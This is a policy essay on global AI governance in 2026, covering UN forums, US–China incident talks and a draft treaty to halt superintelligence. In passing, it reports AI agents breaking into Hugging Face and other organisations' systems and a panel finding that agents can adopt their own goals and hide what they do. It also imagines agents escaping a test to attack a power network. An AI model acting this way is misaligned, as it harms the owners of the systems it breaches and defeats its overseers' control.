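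Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank. Britain also voted in favour, but urged the panel's members to publish how they would handle evidence and disagreement. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 cast no vote, so the result shows very little opposition but somewhat less active support than the margin suggests.

The final list of panel members included two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The members wrote their preliminary report in about three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and released it on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already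 break them. It estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent.

The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act. This is an argument for acting early, though the panel doesn't specify which action to take. The report reflects a broad consensus, though members don't have to endorse every point. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

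On 21 September the panel published its first brief, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

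That definition could be useful to treaty drafters because the panel that produced it included experts from rival countries. Drafters would still need to add a test for "reliably" before an inspector could apply it. Some members were wary of how others might use their work. At an event the same day, Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said experts still disagree about what one can extrapolate from the evidence.

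### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Under the 2025 resolution, the dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice for up to two days a year, and it has no power to make decisions. An early negotiating paper from the UN (2025) had provided for "non-binding outputs", which could have included a joint declaration. The final resolution provides only for a summary written by the two co-chairs, so governments don't have to agree on its wording.

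Delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gave a figure of more than 3,000 participants, and other reports gave figures of up to 4,200. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He was presumably referring to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter, a binding treaty.

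The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the summary of the Geneva meeting. The co-chairs found growing agreement that AI has great promise if governments weigh its risks and build capacity, that countries are very unequal in computing power and skills, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government can manage AI alone. None of this would help someone draft limits on frontier AI, even though the resolution listed safe and trustworthy systems first among its topics.

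The convergence on human rights is also doubtful. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the national statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those by Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries). The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly asked for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars think universal access to AI is the only theme on which the dialogue could produce commitments. That fits what governments asked for in the earlier consultations, but the United States is the country least likely to agree to it.

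Guterres used the opening to propose a pledge on child safety. Donmez (2026) quotes the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, as telling governments they needn't wait for a structure "that all 193 member states agree in common" before protecting children. The UN is also considering a fund to help poorer countries with AI.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the dialogue when it meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs have a harder task this time, because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The result will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue and on what terms. A government that dislikes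 either body can therefore try to weaken it, and one that wants a treaty can ask for a negotiating mandate.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The news site Arab48 adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. The United States, Britain and the EU are not among the founders. Most of the founders have no frontier AI developer, so they probably joined for access to technology and training.

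According to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, the World AI Cooperation Organization is an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN body. Guterres's attendance at the signing lent it some prestige but created no legal link to the UN. The organisation could still make a formal agreement with the UN later, as the International Organization for Migration did when it became a related organisation in 2016, having begun outside the UN in 1951.

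An agreement that sets up an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so China now has a binding AI text of its own. But the announced terms cover the organisation's aims and seat and do not limit what members may build. The announcement also omitted the number of ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. The organisation might provide a future treaty on frontier AI with a secretariat and a group of states used to working together. However, Washington would be unlikely to accept a secretariat in Shanghai, so the organisation could also make it harder for states to agree on a shared secretariat for such a treaty.

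### Whether these forums prepare a treaty or replace one

Guterres argues that governments need a shared understanding of AI before they can adopt shared principles and commitments, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, reports that the moderator of a side event made a similar point, saying that meetings like the dialogue can give direction "while regulation follows".

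Climate policy is the usual precedent. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. That December the General Assembly opened negotiations, and in May 1992 the negotiators adopted the climate convention. But it set no binding limits on emissions, mainly because the United States refused them. Shared evidence helped governments agree on a treaty quickly, though they left their main disagreement unresolved.

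Governments approve the summaries of the climate reports line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown later. The AI panel publishes its reports without government approval, so it was able to release a brief about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But any government can dismiss its findings as the opinions of 40 people. Line-by-line approval would probably be too slow for AI. As a compromise, governments could approve only the definitions, which change less often than the evidence.

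The opposing view is that these forums give governments a place to refer the subject so that they don't have to negotiate. Officials at the Geneva meetings came close to saying this. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Baerbock as saying that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's communications technology agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current climate. That same week, the ITU launched a commission of heads of state and company executives that included no civil society members and neither the American nor the Chinese government.

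The ITU offers technical standards as an alternative. In March 2025 it adopted one for comparing the performance of foundation models, the large systems behind most AI products, and a state-backed Chinese academy now leads work on turning it into a testing system. Companies follow standards voluntarily, but a law or government contract can make them binding. World Trade Organization rules also direct members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. This route can work without a treaty conference, and it favours whoever sends the most engineers, as China has recognised. However, a standard that specifies how to test a model can't by itself oblige a government to stop a model that fails.

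American behaviour gives some support to both views. The American delegate spoke of attempts to "regulate or stifle" technology, which suggests that the administration expects the UN forums to lead to rules. If it thought they were a harmless substitute for a treaty, it could have ignored them, as it could ignore most UN panels. Yet it willingly endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which created no permanent body. The administration seems to object to institutions with their own mandates much more than to texts.

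One way to test the two views is to check whether wording, definitions or bodies from non-binding forums later appeared in binding rules. The record below is current to early December 2026.

| Non-binding source | Later use in binding rules |
|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system, revised in 2023 | Nearly the same wording in the Council of Europe convention, and a similar definition in the EU's AI Act |
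| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | A phrase on loss of control in the AI Act's introductory recitals |
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | A similar duty to publish safety policies in California's frontier AI law of 2025 |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations | None known |
| General Assembly resolutions of 2024 | None known |
| Military AI summit texts | None known |
| UN panel's definition of loss of control, 2026 | None known |

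The OECD definition is the clearest success, because the Council of Europe convention took it from the OECD and the convention's explanatory report acknowledges this. The report also lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations. A recital in the AI Act borrows the declaration's words about "unintended issues of control" almost exactly, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and impose no duties. The Californian case is weaker evidence, because several companies had published safety policies before they went to Seoul, and lawmakers could have copied those.

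In each of these cases, someone was already writing binding rules or wanted to. The Council of Europe and the EU were already negotiating theirs when the OECD revised its definition and Britain held its summit. The forums supplied wording, but none has yet led governments to open treaty negotiations on frontier AI. The newer UN bodies have had only a few months, so the lack of negotiations should not count against them.

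The co-chairs' consultations for May 2027 will be a better test. If the "common understandings" include a definition of loss of control or of an AI incident, and a law or treaty later uses it, the UN forums will have done some of the preparation that Guterres has in mind. A negotiating mandate from the review that follows would be much stronger evidence. If governments only renew the panel and dialogue and schedule another meeting, the critics will have the stronger argument.

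## The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China could agree on limits with each other and a few chip-making states without waiting for the UN. Their officials first met to discuss AI in 2024. By early December 2026, the talks had produced a shared sentence about nuclear weapons, a promise of further dialogue, and a plan for a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement includes this.

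### Geneva and Lima in 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They signed nothing and issued separate summaries. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese wrote that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. More than two years passed without another official dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

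The leaders made more progress when they met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the firmest result of the talks because both governments published it in matching words. It was probably easy to agree to, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

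The sentence covers only the final decision. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and strategy, points out that AI could also distort the warnings and advice that reach the person deciding. A president with full control of the decision could still base it on a false alarm. In simulated crises, some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have been more likely to recommend nuclear options.

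### Beijing and Washington in 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, however, that the leaders wanted an AI dialogue, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The only official record of the agreement therefore came from spoken remarks, and China's were more formal than those of the United States.

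Chinese officials had a new reason to talk because Anthropic had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. It later began to worry that American companies would build such tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed.

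Diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 round, whereas trade negotiators run the current one, as Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) notes. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the current round, have direct access to their presidents, which the 2024 delegates mostly lacked. But they also negotiate over tariffs, so a trade dispute can now spread quickly to the AI talks.

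Reuters reported in July that the two governments would hold their first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency before Xi's visit to Washington in September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Trump has similarly said that China wants to slow an American lead. Each government can therefore describe the talks at home as a sign of the other's weakness, which makes the talks easier to hold but gives neither a reason to offer much.

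Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September and discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi approved the idea later that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

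China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The ministry added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI "must be kept under human control". The difference in names is harmless in a press release but would matter in a treaty, because most people who use "superintelligence" mean a system far beyond any that exists, and a lawyer could argue that a rule on superintelligence did not yet apply to anything.

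### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They also discussed trade, farm goods and Iran, so they can't have discussed AI in much detail. Xi again asked for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

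The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and not to let AI be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

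Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. Requiring humans to take part in "any" military decision would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while a rule covering only "major" actions would allow it to do so for small strikes. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds still counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. He also said China's army wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

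Xi's words fit Bessent's account but don't confirm it, because Xi has often called for human control of AI in general. American conduct doesn't confirm it either. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats at the conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva were still resisting binding rules. In late September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Until China repeats Bessent's claim or someone publishes a text, it is safest to treat the claim as one government's description of a conversation.

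Trump told reporters on 20 November that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). A day earlier he had rejected "globalist" regulation in front of the other Asia-Pacific leaders. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal with Xi. He told Fox News that he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

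Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three leaders. Officials had discussed the role of AI in nuclear command systems beforehand, according to Zerkalo.az, citing the South China Morning Post. In their declaration, the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no commitment on AI in the declaration, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with it.

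| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Concern about Chinese misuse | Objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | In writing | In writing, same wording |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue | Spoken; absent from the fact sheet | Spoken, by the foreign ministry |
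| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | In writing, as "SI" | In writing, as "AI", with human control added |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear | Spoken: humans in military decisions, "joint guardrails" | Human control of AI in general |

The Shenzhen talks seem to have been the exchange due by November. The presidents' next chance to say more is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

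### How the incident channel would work

Suppose that AI agents belonging to an American company escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American computers, but could not tell from this alone whether the American government had ordered it. The channel is meant for cases like this. An American official would use it to tell a Chinese counterpart that the attack was an accident, and to explain what the agents were doing and how to stop them.

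The proposal that Bessent and He discussed covered threats to national security, but the name both governments published in September does not limit the mechanism to such threats. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would handle contact on each side. The governments have not publicly answered either question. According to Reuters' sources, cited in a VOA report (2026), the mechanism was still not operating in mid-November, and officials relied on direct contact between senior people. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described the mechanism's scope and operation as unclear.

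A hotline message calling an attack an accident would have to come with evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche supports a hotline but finds it unclear how either country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The company's records of what its agents did would help most, if the company were willing to show them to a foreign government.

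### What the companies would have to report

Lizzi C. Lee and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in a Project Syndicate article, published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, that neither government can share information it doesn't have. In the United States, no federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about security incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but not to notify a regulator or meet a deadline. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on reporting arrangements but has no regulatory powers.

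Some U.S. states require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most of them to a state emergency office. But a message meant to stop a foreign government from retaliating would have to be sent within hours.

The American government also has little capacity to judge a report. Its main AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has $15 million a year compared with almost $90 million for Britain's equivalent, though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released only one.

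Chinese authorities have more power over companies than American authorities do, but several bodies share it. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission each supervise part of the industry, and none is a central AI safety agency. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. Officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, so the government may be about to tighten its control.

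Lee and Hedlin want Washington to require testing of the most advanced models and to set rules for outside auditors. An industry association or agency would choose and pay the auditors, so that they don't depend on the company they audit. Lee and Hedlin also want Beijing to set up something like the American task force and to divide the work clearly between its agencies. Chinese open-weight models are a further difficulty, because a developer can see much less of what people do with a model after publishing it, and may have nothing to report when someone in a third country uses it for an attack.

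Either country can make these domestic reforms without the other's permission. The reforms would also be useful under any later treaty, which would require companies to report to governments in much the same way.

### Why this is not arms control

War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce the chance of an accidental war, rather than as arms control. An arms control agreement limits what a state may build, keep or use, and nothing the two governments published in 2026 does that. Both can train models of any size, and the channel has no inspectors and no penalty for staying silent.

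If the governments wrote down Bessent's rule on military decisions, it would be a small arms control measure, because it would forbid certain uses of a weapon. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside.

Confidence-building measures suit the United States and China because they require little of either government, which is also why they achieve little. A government that expects to win a race will not accept limits, but it may still want to avoid an unintended war. It can also drop such a measure easily. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces that European states exchange under the Vienna Document, a confidence-building agreement last updated in 2011.

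### The hotline and the navies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. Staff monitored it day and night and sent test messages every hour. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship in 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to help the crew, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States had joined the war.

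The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to stop American and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing each other and sometimes colliding. It did not reduce either fleet, but it required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended most other cooperation.

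| | 1963 hotline | 1972 agreement | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Slow messages in a nuclear crisis | Collisions and mock attacks at sea | Mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack |
| Operators | Duty staff at all hours | The two navies | Not announced |
| Written rules | Technical details of the link | Forbidden manoeuvres and agreed signals | None published |
| Who controls the source of danger | The two governments | The two navies | Mostly private companies |
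| Practice | Hourly tests | Yearly reviews | None known |

Both Cold War agreements covered a narrow danger that each side had already experienced. The people who carried them out also commanded the forces involved, so an admiral who promised that his ships would keep their distance could order them to. Bessent can't give OpenAI's agents such an order, and at the moment he might not hear about an incident until the company chose to tell him.

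A collision between two ships is also obvious to both crews, but an AI incident may be invisible to one side. Reporting it would reveal how capable the model is and where its security failed, whereas the navies could complain about a ship's dangerous turn without revealing much.

More basically, the channel works only if both sides answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat such contact as a favour to withhold when relations are bad, which is when a hotline is most useful. In July 2024 it also suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The channel would be harder to suspend if duty officers ran it and exchanged routine messages every day, as the hotline's operators did, than if it depended on a call between Bessent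 and He.

The Cold War hotlines also developed slowly. Washington and Moscow added centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks in 1987 and extended them to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. An AI channel could also start small, perhaps with one agreed type of incident, such as an AI system that breaks into infrastructure without orders.

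### Chips, copying and Pax Silica

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington took two steps against Chinese technology. On Sunday 15 November, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, its supply-chain grouping, had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, promised to act together against economic coercion and to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. On Monday, the administration tightened its rules to close a loophole, described in CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres abroad. On Tuesday, Beijing threatened countermeasures.

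The presidents still met on Thursday, and Beijing did not mention the chip restrictions in its account of the meeting. Both governments seem to be keeping the safety talks separate from the technology dispute, at least in public. That protects the talks but leaves negotiators with little to trade. Chinese companies want more computing power, and American officials might in theory offer some in return for limits on AI training that both sides could check.

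Neither government is ready for that exchange. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours sales, but Bessent, who runs the AI talks, is more hawkish. Chinese officials are also divided. The United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip by May, but Chinese officials held up the purchases because some of them feared dependence on American technology. Chip sales are therefore a weak concession to offer, because China may not accept them.

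Export controls also give Washington a reason not to negotiate. They already restrict China's training compute without limiting American developers, whereas a treaty would limit both. Beijing would find a joint cap on training much more attractive if it replaced the controls than if it were added to them.

The dispute over copying affects the talks more directly. The White House accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Such an exchange is useful for safety, but a detailed test can also show a competitor a model's abilities and weaknesses. American companies that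 believe their technology is being stolen will want to share as little as possible. If Washington also counted a copied model as an "incident", the channel could fill with accusations and become useless for emergencies.

In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is untrue, since OpenAI has admitted that its own agents broke into other organisations' systems. It is also an awkward start for a channel meant to let each side admit such accidents. Timing is another risk, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and the same officials would have to extend it and finish the channel.

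### Whether small steps lead to a treaty

Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too highly as a competitive tool to take aggressive joint action. Other analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) think modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right about Trump, even the talks would be at risk as that lead narrowed.

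The Cold War record doesn't support the optimists, even though some small agreements came shortly before large ones. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but they had been negotiating on tests since 1958. The two superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before the SALT I accords on nuclear weapons, but they had been negotiating on SALT since 1969. The small agreements therefore can't have led to the large ones. The fear of war and the wish for better relations probably produced both.

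Europe offers a better example. In 1975 the Helsinki Accords asked states to announce large military exercises in advance. In 1986 a follow-up agreement in Stockholm made inspections of these exercises compulsory, and the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors on its territory. The following year it agreed to much more intrusive inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then officials had some experience with inspectors, but the change also needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and took 11 years, which may be too long for frontier AI.

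However, a hotline could let leaders look responsible while they keep racing. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Trump has an incentive to settle for "joint guardrails" with no content, because they let him respond to voters and Democrats without restricting any company. His party lost both houses of Congress in November, voters had turned against unlimited data centre construction, and some Democrats want Congress to pause advanced AI development.

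There is little sign so far that the talks have displaced anything stronger. They had no treaty negotiation to replace, and the Cold War measures didn't stop governments from limiting weapons when they wanted to. The greater danger is that the talks stay too vague to be useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to settle every dispute. For AI, that would mean a published definition of an incident, a named office in each capital and a law requiring companies to report to that office. A treaty drafter could reuse all three, whereas another promise of human control would add little to the one made in Lima.

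## Draft AI treaties written outside government

The United States and China are working on how to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has proposed limiting what companies may train. Researchers and campaigners outside government have drafted several treaties that would. These drafts are not binding, and no governments are negotiating over them. But they contain the most specific rules available, so a diplomat who had to produce a treaty quickly would probably start from them.

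The fullest draft is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but allow people to keep using existing AI. Each of its 15 articles comes with precedents, mostly from arms control. None of the articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force. If negotiators added nothing on these points, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and every negotiating state would have to consent before the agreement took effect.

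### The articles of the MIRI agreement

Under Article I, parties promise not to build superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and an inspector would only have to prove the breach.

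Article III would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector could refuse, so each government could veto the other country's runs in this range. Smaller runs would need no permission. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep running those models, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The technical body could exempt safe activities, such as work on medical technology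 or self-driving cars.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. They would also have to update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track its output, and a data centre would have to switch off its chips if inspectors couldn't verify its work.

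Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or produce faster AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The paper argues that this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

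Article X of the MIRI agreement allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The two powers would therefore have to rely on their intelligence agencies to investigate each other's suspected secret sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the agreement's text cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it.

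Under Article XI, a party accused of a violation would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII would allow parties, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, including those of states that never joined. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

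The remaining articles cover revision and withdrawal. The technical body could test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds needed revising. The council could amend the agreement for all parties by consensus, and would hold a review conference every three years. A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other states could attack its data centres if it seemed to be working on superintelligence. By comparison, a state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives three months' notice and has no duty to surrender its reactors.

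An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same limits on training but gave other states far more power. Each party had one vote in an annual conference. A 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, could order an inspection by majority vote. The later version is easier for the United States and China to accept, because neither can be outvoted. Other states have less reason to trust the result, but they would have a strong incentive to join, because parties could not sell AI chips to outsiders without special permission.

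### The 16-chip limit

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 16 chips perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

A run of 10^22 FLOP would therefore take about 18 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent of maximum speed and a less precise number format that the H100 processes twice as fast. Their figures are better for setting a limit, since a cheater would use the faster format.

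Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the rule on medium-sized runs within weeks, probably without being noticed, but would need years to complete a run large enough to be forbidden. The 16 chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the limit by accident.

The stated reason for such a strict limit is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. The limit can look excessive because 16 chips would take about 500 years to complete a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP. But if the compute requirement fell threefold a year, after six years the same chips could match that run in about eight months.

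### Objections to a halt without an end date

The agreement would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They also want strong controls on misuse, an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence, and agreement among experts on the methods. But they leave the exact conditions open. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to end it.

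Some critics who also fear superintelligence would rather let capabilities rise slowly under strict control. They argue that safety researchers learn more from experiments on stronger models and could use those models as assistants. A ban on research might therefore delay the discoveries that are supposed to end the halt. They also doubt that an agreement could survive several decades of changing governments.

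The drafters reply that early systems of this kind may not be trustworthy, and that a system able to solve the hardest safety problems may already be too dangerous to build. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think nobody can know whether it would be enough. Their text also allows exemptions for safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

This is a reasonable case for a long halt, but it doesn't settle who would end one. Negotiators could make the restrictions expire after, say, ten years unless the council renewed them. If the council decided by consensus, either power could then end the halt by withholding its consent. Whether the restrictions expire or continue by default would determine which government has to persuade the other, so the two would probably fight over the default as hard as over the thresholds.

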